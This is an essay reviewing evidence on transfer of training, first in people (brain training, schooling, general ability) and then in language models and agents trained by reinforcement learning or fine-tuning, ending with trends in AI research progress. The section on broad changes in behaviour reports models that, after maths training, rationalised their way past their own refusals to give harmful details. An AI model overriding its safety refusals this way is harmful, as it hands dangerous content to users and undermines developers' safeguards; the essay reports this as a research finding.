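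The theory has a weakness, which is that it doesn't specify in advance what counts as an element. If maths lessons improved somebody's legal work, we could always say afterwards that the shared element was careful reading. The theory is more useful when researchers can say which mental processes two tasks have in common. For example, *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* describes an experiment with 89 children in three groups, one of which received six sessions of working-memory training. The trained children got better at exact calculation, which requires holding intermediate results in mind, but had no specific gain in approximate calculation. That fits the theory, but the result needs replication because each group had only about 30 children.

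### Brain training

In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a much larger experiment, in which 11,430 people trained online several times a week for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider mix including memory, attention and maths, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at every task they practised, but the training didn't improve their performance on untrained tasks, even closely related ones.

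*Online games training aging brains* criticises this trial because many participants trained too little. In its own study, games produced modest gains in reasoning, but no benefit on two measures of working memory, two of divided attention and two of task switching. A stricter trial, *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, gave 103 healthy older adults three months of either a brain-training app or a control activity. The app's users got better at the app's tasks but at nothing else the researchers measured.

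Even three months of training may be too short to show a benefit. Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019) studied 60,222 people who took tests online, some of whom had used brain training programs for much longer than others (*A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*). Those who did brain training scored no better on working memory, reasoning or verbal ability than those who didn't. This was a survey, so it could have missed a real benefit if people who worry about their memory are more likely to take up brain training. The result still makes a large benefit less likely.

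### What control groups remove

People often do better on a second test whether or not they trained in between. *Brain training improves recovery after stroke but waiting list improves equally* reports that stroke patients who trained improved on the training tasks and several others, and were still better four weeks after the training ended. Patients on the waiting list improved about as much.

A waiting list is a passive control group. It controls for the effects of time and of having seen the test before, but people who train may try harder because they expect to improve. An active control group does a different demanding task that its members also expect to work.

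The choice of control group makes a large difference to the results. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess, music and working-memory training in children and found small to moderate benefits, which got smaller as the experiments got better. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, then combined the meta-analyses themselves, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the far-transfer results in standard deviations:

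| Training | All studies | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory, typical children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than other studies. The figures on the left average 0.12 across all kinds of training, or 1.8 points on an IQ scale, and those on the right average zero. The chess result rests on only three samples with active controls. Near transfer, for instance from one memory task to another, remained after the same adjustments. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019) likewise found far-transfer effects close to zero in 50 studies of one commercial working-memory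 program.

Chance could explain why some individual studies still report large effects. In the studies of far transfer with active controls, the results varied about as much as we would expect from chance alone, so they give little reason to think that some programs work and others don't. Gobet and Sala use a simulation from a statistics textbook to show how widely results can vary by chance. It generated 30 imaginary studies, averaging 40 people each, of a correlation whose true value was always 0.33, and the results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56.

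Au and colleagues disagree about the control groups: they also combined earlier meta-analyses, but found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala reply that Au's analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer, where the type of control mainly matters. They also think many "active" controls weren't active enough. One laboratory in Padua reported unusually large benefits from memory training, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives.

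These programs do very little for general ability, even if active controls hide some of the benefit. If any demanding activity strengthened a general mechanism, the trained group and the active control group would both improve, and the difference between them would be zero. The comparison that includes passive controls should then show a large effect, but the effect is only 0.12.

### Schooling

School is a much longer and broader kind of training, and its effects on test scores are easier to find. People who stay in education longer have higher IQs, partly because children with higher scores tend to stay on. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets with over 600,000 people, using only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this selection.

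| Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
| --- | --- |
| People with similar earlier test scores who then had more or less education | 1.2 |
| People who did or didn't have to stay longer because of a change in the law | 2.1 |
| Children in adjacent school years because of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The highest figure comes from children who were about ten years old on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of whether those gains lasted into adulthood.

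*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines a different problem with the lowest figure. Tests contain random error, so matching people on an earlier test doesn't fully match them on ability. Suppose future graduates are truly 10 points ahead before university, and 80% of the variance in test scores within each group reflects real differences. Adjusting for the early test then removes only 8 of the 10 points. The other 2 will look like an effect of university even if university has no effect. Spread over three years of study, that is about 0.7 points a year, more than half of the 1.2.

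The changes in the law are probably the best evidence. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in when the reform reached their area. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per year of school. Across all such studies, the gains were no smaller in older people, up to an average age of 71, than at 18. Correcting for publication bias lowers the average gain from 2.1 to 1.4 points. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* uses genetic differences between people as a natural experiment and estimates a gain of 0.16 standard deviations per year, or 2.4 points. It also finds that intelligence affects education.

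School raises test scores, but the gains may not come from transfer. Schools teach reading, arithmetic and science directly, and training in each domain separately can produce broad gains. In the cut-off studies, a year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of taught subjects and by 3.8 on other tests. If we treat the taught subjects as trained domains and the other tests as untrained ones, the transfer ratio is 3.8/6.2, or about 0.6. That is high compared with brain training, but it probably overestimates transfer, since the "other" tests included vocabulary and children learn a lot of words at school.

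### General ability or specific skills?

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether schooling raises g or a collection of specific skills, because most of their studies reported separate tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had addressed this with 1,091 Scots, most of whom took an intelligence test at 11 and all of whom were followed up at about 70 with a battery of ten tests. They compared three statistical models:

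- Education raises g, and g raises the test scores.
- Education raises g and also raises some scores directly.
- Education raises some scores directly and has no effect on g.

The models predict different patterns of gains. If education works only through g, a test that depends twice as strongly on g should gain twice as much. The third model fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra links. It needed direct links from education to seven of the ten tests. The other three tests, in which people had to remember and rearrange digits, letters or positions, all measure working memory.

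I would not read "specific" as "narrow" here, since seven tests out of ten is most of the battery.

All three models also fitted the data reasonably well in absolute terms. The final tests came sixty years after the schooling, with work, illness and ageing in between. Ritchie and colleagues accept that school might raise general ability early in life and the effect then fade.

Later evidence from children seems to support a general effect more strongly. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 and separated the effect of a school year from that of getting older. A year of school raised knowledge-based scores by 0.22 standard deviations, and reasoning and working memory by 0.14 each. A general score extracted from all the tests also rose.

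But a general score can rise without any general mechanism improving. For example, if five tests all correlate at 0.5 and school raises scores on only two of them, by 0.3 standard deviations each, the general score still rises. The sum of the five scores has a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9, so the increase is 0.6/3.9, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Judd and colleagues didn't compare the three models that Ritchie and colleagues did, so the two studies conflict mainly over working memory, which Judd's group measured with a single task.

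### Strong correlations without far transfer

Thorndike and Woodworth thought correlations were a more convenient test of transfer than training experiments. If practice at one task improved another, people who had practised the first should do better at both. They knew that a correlation could also come from inborn ability, but they took the absence of one as evidence against transfer, and cited unpublished data on Columbia students whose test scores were almost unrelated. Three years later, Spearman found strong correlations among the schoolboys he studied. This didn't overturn the training results, because people can be good at two tasks without practice at one having improved the other.

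Suppose memory and reasoning scores correlate at 0.5 in a group, and a course adds 10 points to everyone's memory score and nothing to their reasoning score. The transfer ratio is zero, but the correlation is still 0.5 because each person is as far from the group's average as before.

Chess masters are more intelligent than average, but the better experiments suggest that chess lessons don't make children more intelligent. The likely explanation is that intelligent people are more inclined to take up chess or to get good at it.

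People who improve most on a trained task can also improve most on reasoning tests without any transfer from one to the other. For example, somebody who sleeps badly before the first session and well before the last will improve on both. The correlation therefore does not establish that training works for some people, although some researchers argue that it does. Gobet and Sala make the statistical version of this point, and add that if the average effect is truly zero and some people benefit, the training must be harming others.

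### Faster learning and useful tools

All of these tests measure what people can do after training. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that training might leave other abilities unchanged and still help people improve at them faster. If children normally gain 10 points a year in geometry and training raises this to 12, trained children will score the same as untrained children on the last day of training and 2 points higher a year later.

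Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, studied 572 German children aged six and seven. They randomly chose 15 of 31 classes to do half an hour of working-memory training a day for 25 school days, in place of ordinary lessons. Working memory improved at once. Geometry, reasoning and the ability to hold back an impulse showed no significant benefit at first, but after 12 to 13 months the trained children were ahead in these by 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. Three years later they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

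This is the best evidence against Gobet and Sala's conclusion, because most earlier studies of typical children stopped measuring within a few months. But the effects are surprisingly large. About 12 hours of training apparently improved reasoning more than a school year did in Judd and colleagues' study. The school-track result also comes from a parent survey that covered only 393 of the children. Until somebody repeats the experiment, it seems reasonable to treat delayed far transfer as no more than a serious possibility.

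Reading also works differently, because it gives children a tool for learning other subjects. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob list reading among the possible reasons why school raises test scores, although the evidence for it is disputed. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school may also raise scores by teaching strategies that help with memory and reasoning, and by demanding more of those abilities than a job would. In the earlier cost model, tools and faster learning reduce the training each new domain needs, but the transfer ratio between domains can stay close to zero.

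### Limits particular to human training

Short training could explain many of the null results. If a school year has 900 hours of lessons and raises IQ by 2.1 points, 12 hours of equally effective training would raise it by about 0.03 points, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. The experiments are therefore evidence against the quick, large gains that brain-training companies advertise, but they provide little evidence about the effects of thousands of hours of training.

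The content of the training matters too. A memory game exercises a few processes on a few kinds of material, whereas school covers many subjects and gives children years to use one skill while learning another. Nobody has separated these influences by teaching one subject for as many hours as a whole school year and testing the children on everything else.

The age of the trainees seems less important. In studies with active controls, working-memory training produced no more far transfer in children than in adults. In the studies of changes in the law, which affected pupils aged about 7 to 19, the gain per year of schooling didn't depend significantly on age. Berger and colleagues trained no older group, so their results may still depend on how young the children were. A language model's developer faces fewer of these limits and can train the whole network on more material than a person could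 read in a lifetime.

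## Training experiments on AI models

Researchers can control transfer experiments better with AI models than with people, because they can train identical copies of one model on different subjects. Any differences between the copies afterwards must come from the training or from chance. But a model's score can still rise just because it has learned to give its answers in the expected form, as may have happened on the planning test ACPBench.

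### Eighteen published models

Hu and colleagues began with 18 models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, and compared each with its starting model on 16 tests. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains that the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

The changes varied widely around these averages, from −26 to +30 points in the trained domains and from −28 to +24 in the others. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the trained domains. The average gain also depends entirely on two coding models from the same family. Without them, the average change is −0.2 points in the trained domains and −3.7 in the others.

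One of those two models, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 0.5% to 76.8% on a test of writing short programs. Its starting model can't have been that bad at programming, since a smaller model from the same series scored 67.3%. The starting model presumably wrote programs that the marking program couldn't read.

Training in either maths or code seemed to improve performance in the other. Models trained only on maths gained 2.2 points in maths and 4.8 in code, and models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in maths. The 7-billion-parameter coding model inflates the 15.4-point figure too, because it went from 11% to 80% on a school maths test. On knowledge-intensive tests, the models trained on maths, code or both lost an average of 0.3 points.

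### Three copies of one model

To isolate the effect of the subject, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. Besides their maths-trained model, they trained two more copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with identical settings, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 knowledge-intensive problems. These are the changes in points, with every test in a domain given equal weight:

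| Trained on | Maths tests | Code tests | Knowledge-intensive tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge-intensive problems | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Maths training helped with code, but code training didn't help with maths. Again, neither helped with the knowledge-intensive tests.

The strangest result is in the last row, where training on knowledge-intensive problems improved the model's maths but made it worse at knowledge-intensive problems. The model did learn something, since its reward on the practice problems rose by 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes the steps that maths needs, so practising it helps with both. But they had also removed questions that only required recalling a fact. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers but doesn't supply the facts a model lacked when it got an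 answer wrong, so the model could practise reading and reasoning without learning any medicine. That could explain why it didn't improve, but not why it got worse. Much of the decline came from one finance test, on which all three copies did worse than before.

Changes of a point or two may not mean much here. The researchers repeated the maths training for longer, and after one pass through the problems the new model should have been nearly identical to the original. It scored 72.6% on MATH-500, a standard maths test, while the original had scored 87.1%. The direction of the result looks more reliable than its size. At all twelve points tested in the longer run, the model was better at maths than at the start and worse, on average, at everything else. The gap grew from 2 points after 100 training steps to 6 after 1,200.

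### A larger model trained on maths

Huan and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning with their 14-billion-parameter model. The table compares the copy trained on maths by reinforcement learning with one fine-tuned on maths solutions that included long reasoning:

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
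| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on maths improved every one of these scores, whereas Hu and colleagues' maths-trained copy got worse on average outside maths and code.

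Huan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues disagree partly because they used different tests. Huan and colleagues had no test of law or finance. Their medical test is the closest to Hu and colleagues' knowledge-intensive domain, and scores on it rose by only 2.6 points while maths scores rose by 26, a transfer ratio of 0.1. The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement, since Huan and colleagues used about 47,000 maths problems and Hu and colleagues used 40,000.

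Tests on which the starting model scores suspiciously badly can also exaggerate transfer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths by reinforcement learning. It gained 8.2 points in maths and an average of 10.0 points across twelve tests of other reasoning, a transfer ratio of 1.2. But three of the twelve tests account for about 8 of those 10 points. On one of the three, where most questions have ten options, the starting model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing. The average gain on the other nine tests was about 2.7 points, a ratio of 0.3, which is close to the 0.36 for Huan and colleagues' model when ACPBench is excluded.

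The starting models also differed, and this may be the most important difference. Hu and colleagues started with a small model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, while Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained. If learning to reason at length helps in many domains, Huan and colleagues' model could still gain that benefit, while Hu and colleagues' model already had most of it.

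### Learning to reason at length

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, provide good evidence that this kind of reasoning spreads. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the same pretrained 14-billion-parameter model as Huan and colleagues on sets of about 20,000 problems. Most of the solutions included long reasoning by a larger model, which tried ideas, checked them and went back when they failed. One set came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target.

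| Training | Competition maths | Coding | Graduate-level science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Maths | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Maths, with the long reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Training on Countdown, which requires hardly any mathematical knowledge, raised the competition maths score by 27 points. Training on real maths problems with the same final solutions but no long reasoning raised it by only 2 points. A copy trained on code with long reasoning scored 60.3 in competition maths, almost as high as the copy trained on maths.

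So the models mostly carried over a way of working, which is about as close as these experiments come to improving a general mechanism. But a model can probably gain most of that benefit only once. After it has learned to check its work and abandon bad ideas, more maths practice may mainly teach it maths. This would explain why Hu and colleagues found so little transfer, although their much smaller model may also be a reason. A direct test would train two versions of one model on the same maths problems, with only one version already able to reason at length.

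*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied how many maths problems were used to train a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. A tenth of the training set produced 92% of the gain from the full set, and training on the test questions themselves gave no further improvement. The model was probably learning to use abilities it already had, which required few problems.

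### Imitation and forgetting

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning improved maths nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but damaged coding, conversation and instruction-following. The researchers found a similar pattern in more than 20 published models. When the trained models wrote a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model's wording differed from the original model's first choice in only 14 places, compared with 158 for a fine-tuned model. Many of those 158 words were "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively", which are useful in a maths solution but not in an email.

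In the 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues change their explanation from reinforcement learning itself to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's. Supervised fine-tuning can also be on-policy if the developer trains the model on its own good answers. The new explanation seems plausible because training on a model's own answers requires smaller changes to how it writes.

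Many comparisons also give reinforcement learning more material. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained two models with each method on an identical dataset and again found that reinforcement learning generalised while fine-tuning sometimes caused forgetting. But the same problems don't guarantee the same amount of practice. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at every problem, whereas the usual fine-tuning set contained one correct solution. They gradually removed this difference:

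- With one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, fine-tuning transferred worse than reinforcement learning.
- With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, it transferred almost as well.
- With the incorrect attempts included as well, about 138,000 in all, it transferred equally well.

A mixture of 90% solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model did better still. The researchers think larger sets help because they include more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. These results undermine the idea that fine-tuning can only memorise. However, a developer couldn't use this recipe to avoid reinforcement learning, because most of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model already trained that way.

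Some forgetting is also temporary. Ren and colleagues found the same poor transfer from fine-tuning when their model went through the maths problems once. Over eight passes, scores on several other tests fell and then rose above their starting levels. The model's answers first became much longer, often following one unproductive idea after another, and then shortened. If an ability returns while the model practises only maths, the training can't have erased it.

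Poor data can do more lasting damage. After the model trained for eight passes on short human-written solutions of mixed quality, its coding score fell from 37.5 to 20.4, and even its maths got slightly worse.

### Agents in new environments

Maths problems are a poor model of AI research, in which a system has to act, see what happens and decide what to do next. Researchers study this process with agents in simulated environments, each with its own actions and rules. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two models, each copy in a single environment.

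| Model size | Average gain in the trained environment | Average gain in the other four | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 |

Individual results varied much more than this. Training the larger model to use a search engine raised its shopping score from 29 to 47, while training in the grid world lowered it to 10.

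Skills carried over well within a single environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its success rate on hard ones from 17% to 78%. But in maths, Chen and colleagues found that training on hard problems helped with easy ones, while training on easy problems did little for hard ones. Perhaps the hard shopping tasks mainly required knowing how the shop worked, which the model could learn from the easy ones.

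Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with an 8-billion-parameter model and four environments: a shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In 16 of 18 comparisons, training in one environment lowered success in another. As with Hu and colleagues' model, this may be because the model had already learned the skills that transfer easily. It had already received some training in the shop and, in some runs, had also studied examples from the household and the laboratory.

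Training in the laboratory or on Sokoban did the least harm. Liu and colleagues think this is because both present a lot of information and require long plans, while realism seems to matter little. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this. The harm may instead depend on how much the model improved in the environment it trained in. The laboratory run improved least in its own environment, and harm relative to improvement was similar in all four cases, with transfer ratios between −0.10 and −0.16. However, Sokoban training still did less harm than the household run when it was extended until its gain was larger.

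The researchers also tested the idea about information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw during Sokoban training. The model's later success rate at shopping was 24.8%, compared with 15.0% when it trained without those details. Its success rate before any Sokoban training was 34.4%, so the details prevented some of the decline but didn't produce positive transfer.

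### Scale

If larger models transfer more, all these experiments could underestimate what leading systems gain from training in one domain. Ren and colleagues gave the same maths training to four models from one series. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing on any test, even in maths, and mostly learned to write long answers. The larger models improved more widely. The transfer ratio from maths to coding, science and general knowledge was 0.34 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.48 for the one with 14 billion.

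Besides size, a model's starting ability can affect the ratio. Weak models have more room to improve on every test, which can raise it. A 20-billion-parameter model from another series started out weaker than the 14-billion one and had a ratio of 0.90. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better, but some of their comparisons also changed the starting model. Xi and colleagues' two agents had nearly equal ratios.

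*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports strong transfer in a 35-billion-parameter model. Training the model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands raised its score on that task by 14.2 points. Its predictions also improved by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for a protocol that connects models to tools. The ratio of the average gain on these three tasks to the gain on the terminal task is 0.66. The paper attributes the transfer to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within ten training steps, and the model had never been trained to make such predictions, so it may instead have been learning what a good prediction looks like. The four tasks are also more similar to one another than maths is to law.

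None of these models is close in size to a leading model. Transfer may well increase with model size, but leading models have also had far more training and may already have the habits that spread most easily.

### Variety

Training a model in many domains might teach it something that no single domain does. This approach is often called *environment scaling*, but *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that the term covers three different practices: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules.

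*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of task. The smaller, artificial set led to better results in maths, which neither set covered. This suggests that variety helps, although the sets also differed in where the problems came from.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Performance on unfamiliar tool-use tasks improved with each increase. The second increase helped less than the first, but it added only ten environments rather than 25, so we should expect a smaller gain even without the diminishing returns that *EnvFactory* reports. This is also fairly near transfer, from some tools to others.

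Training on a mix of domains doesn't always work. Hu and colleagues trained another copy of their small model on about 13,000 problems from each of their three domains. It gained 1.9 points in code but lost 2.2 on knowledge-intensive tests and 3.6 in maths. *Block-R1* (2026) reports that mixed training did much worse than training in one domain at a time for diffusion language models, which produce text in blocks. Different domains worked best with different block sizes, but mixed training used one size for all of them. Because the conflict was between settings, the result doesn't show that the skills themselves conflict.

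Xi and colleagues report that training agents in one environment after another added new skills with little forgetting, and that mixing the environments gave the best overall balance. So one model can learn several environments even when transfer between them is close to zero. Developers can then spread capability across domains by training a model on each one, provided they can build the environments.

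### Pretraining

These experiments start from pretrained models, so they can't measure how much pretraining on one kind of text helps with another. For example, they can't show whether training on code makes a model better at legal reasoning. To test this, researchers would have to train two models from scratch on equal amounts of text, replacing some of the prose with code for one of them. If they added the code without removing any prose, that model would also get more training. Comparing published models would be even less reliable, because their developers made many other choices differently.

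Pretraining affects how much a model gains from later training. Ren and colleagues found that training on Countdown greatly improved the 14-billion-parameter model's score in competition maths, but raised the 20-billion-parameter model's by less than a point. They suggest that knowing how to search and check helps a model little if it knows too little mathematics.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples from the shop, the household and the laboratory before reinforcement learning. This extra stage helped protect the skills that the examples covered. When the model then trained in the shop, its success in the household fell by 22%, compared with 58% without the extra stage. Sokoban was not among the examples, and shop training lowered success at it by 36% after the extra stage but hardly changed it otherwise. The household examples were the model's own unfiltered attempts, so it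 could keep a skill by rehearsing it without being taught anything new.

### Broad changes in behaviour

Training in a narrow domain can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. After maths training with long reasoning, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested were more likely to help with harmful requests. Their responses would begin with a warning, justify answering on grounds such as a possible educational purpose, and then give the harmful details. Such rationalisations appeared in 67% of one model's responses, compared with 31% after the same maths training without long reasoning and 6% before any training. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles, including its own refusals. If so, a disposition such as persistence may spread further than a skill, because it needs no knowledge of the new domain. The evidence comes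 only from one set of harmful requests and from models that had not had the safety training developers usually give a finished product.

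## The record of AI progress across domains

Outsiders can only track how each new release of a leading model scores, because they can't rerun its training with one domain left out. Since late 2024, scores in maths and programming have risen very quickly, and some other abilities have improved too. The record might show whether the gains in maths and programming led to the others, or whether developers trained each ability separately.

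### Rates of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: Epoch's index of general capability, a combination of several maths tests, METR's time horizon, and scores on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time.

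Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted later scores, mainly over the following six months. Across three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

These three measures mainly test maths and programming, so they can't show whether progress also sped up in law or medicine. WeirdML, the exception, is also a programming test, but a single straight line fitted its scores best, so it showed no clear speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. If that is right, the faster progress in programming didn't extend to this unusual kind. But Epoch had only about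 a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now reach a time horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

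The open-ended tasks went less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. (The bar is presumably lower than usefulness.)

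Models have improved at open-ended work, but it is hard to say whether they have improved more slowly there than in coding. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale measures AI capability in equal units, the way degrees measure temperature. Suppose a model rises from 20% to 40% on a maths test and from 80% to 90% on a law test. It gained twice as many points in maths, but its errors fell by a quarter there and by half in law.

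Time horizons have the advantage of a real unit, but equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

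The doubling time seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But METR has no similar trend for judging philosophical arguments, so progress there can't be compared with the doubling time for software tasks.

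### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful case because it is neither maths nor coding, and professionals have competed against bots for two years. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores from contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. A score of 0 means the team of bots did as well as the team of professionals.

| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
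| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the latest contest, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck. About a year earlier, they led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar result from ForecastBench, a separate test on which AI agents now probably match skilled forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

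Only the best bots have caught up with the professionals. The summer team was made up of the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals also each did better than every bot.

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024 and were soon improving fast at maths and code, but the forecasting bots fell further behind in the first half of 2025. If skill in maths and code carried over to forecasting straight away, the gap should have started to close. Each contest has new questions, so the gap may have widened by chance. The bots' later improvement could also be delayed transfer. For example, a good forecast may require several skills, and the weakest one may have limited the bots until 2026.

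There are at least two other explanations. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI forecaster is usually a leading model inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice. Some of the gain may therefore come from people building better scaffolds. Developers could also have trained models to forecast. New questions may take months to resolve, but developers can use old ones whose outcomes the model hasn't seen and have a program grade the answers. Forecasting is therefore a poor example of a domain where answers can't be graded automatically.

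### Uneven progress in AI research

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models' uneven abilities "jagged". The same unevenness exists within AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs in October 2026, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs trained models. Agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

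The 25% figure is for programming, so models aren't simply good at code and bad at judgement. Perhaps serving code depends more on the company's own systems and hardware. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder ones in one category than in another.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research, partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that can be graded automatically. He compares benchmark and company figures for the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the length extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the one from inside Google.

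The 80% threshold probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Some tasks that researchers hand over may have no solution, and if a fifth of them don't, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. At 50% success the gap looks closer to tenfold, since OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and METR's best figure is 27 hours. The comparison is rough because those numbers come from different models, but even a tenfold gap is large.

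### Which tasks hold up the rest

How quickly AI can improve itself may depend more on the research tasks it does badly than on the ones it does well. Suppose a research project takes ten days: four to write code, three to watch training runs, and three to decide what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and monitoring ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 days, which is 2.7 times as fast. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over 3 days. But if AI makes the coding and monitoring ten times faster and the deciding twice as fast, the project takes 2.2 days, which is 4.5 times as fast.

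The share of work that AI does can be a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, research could go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

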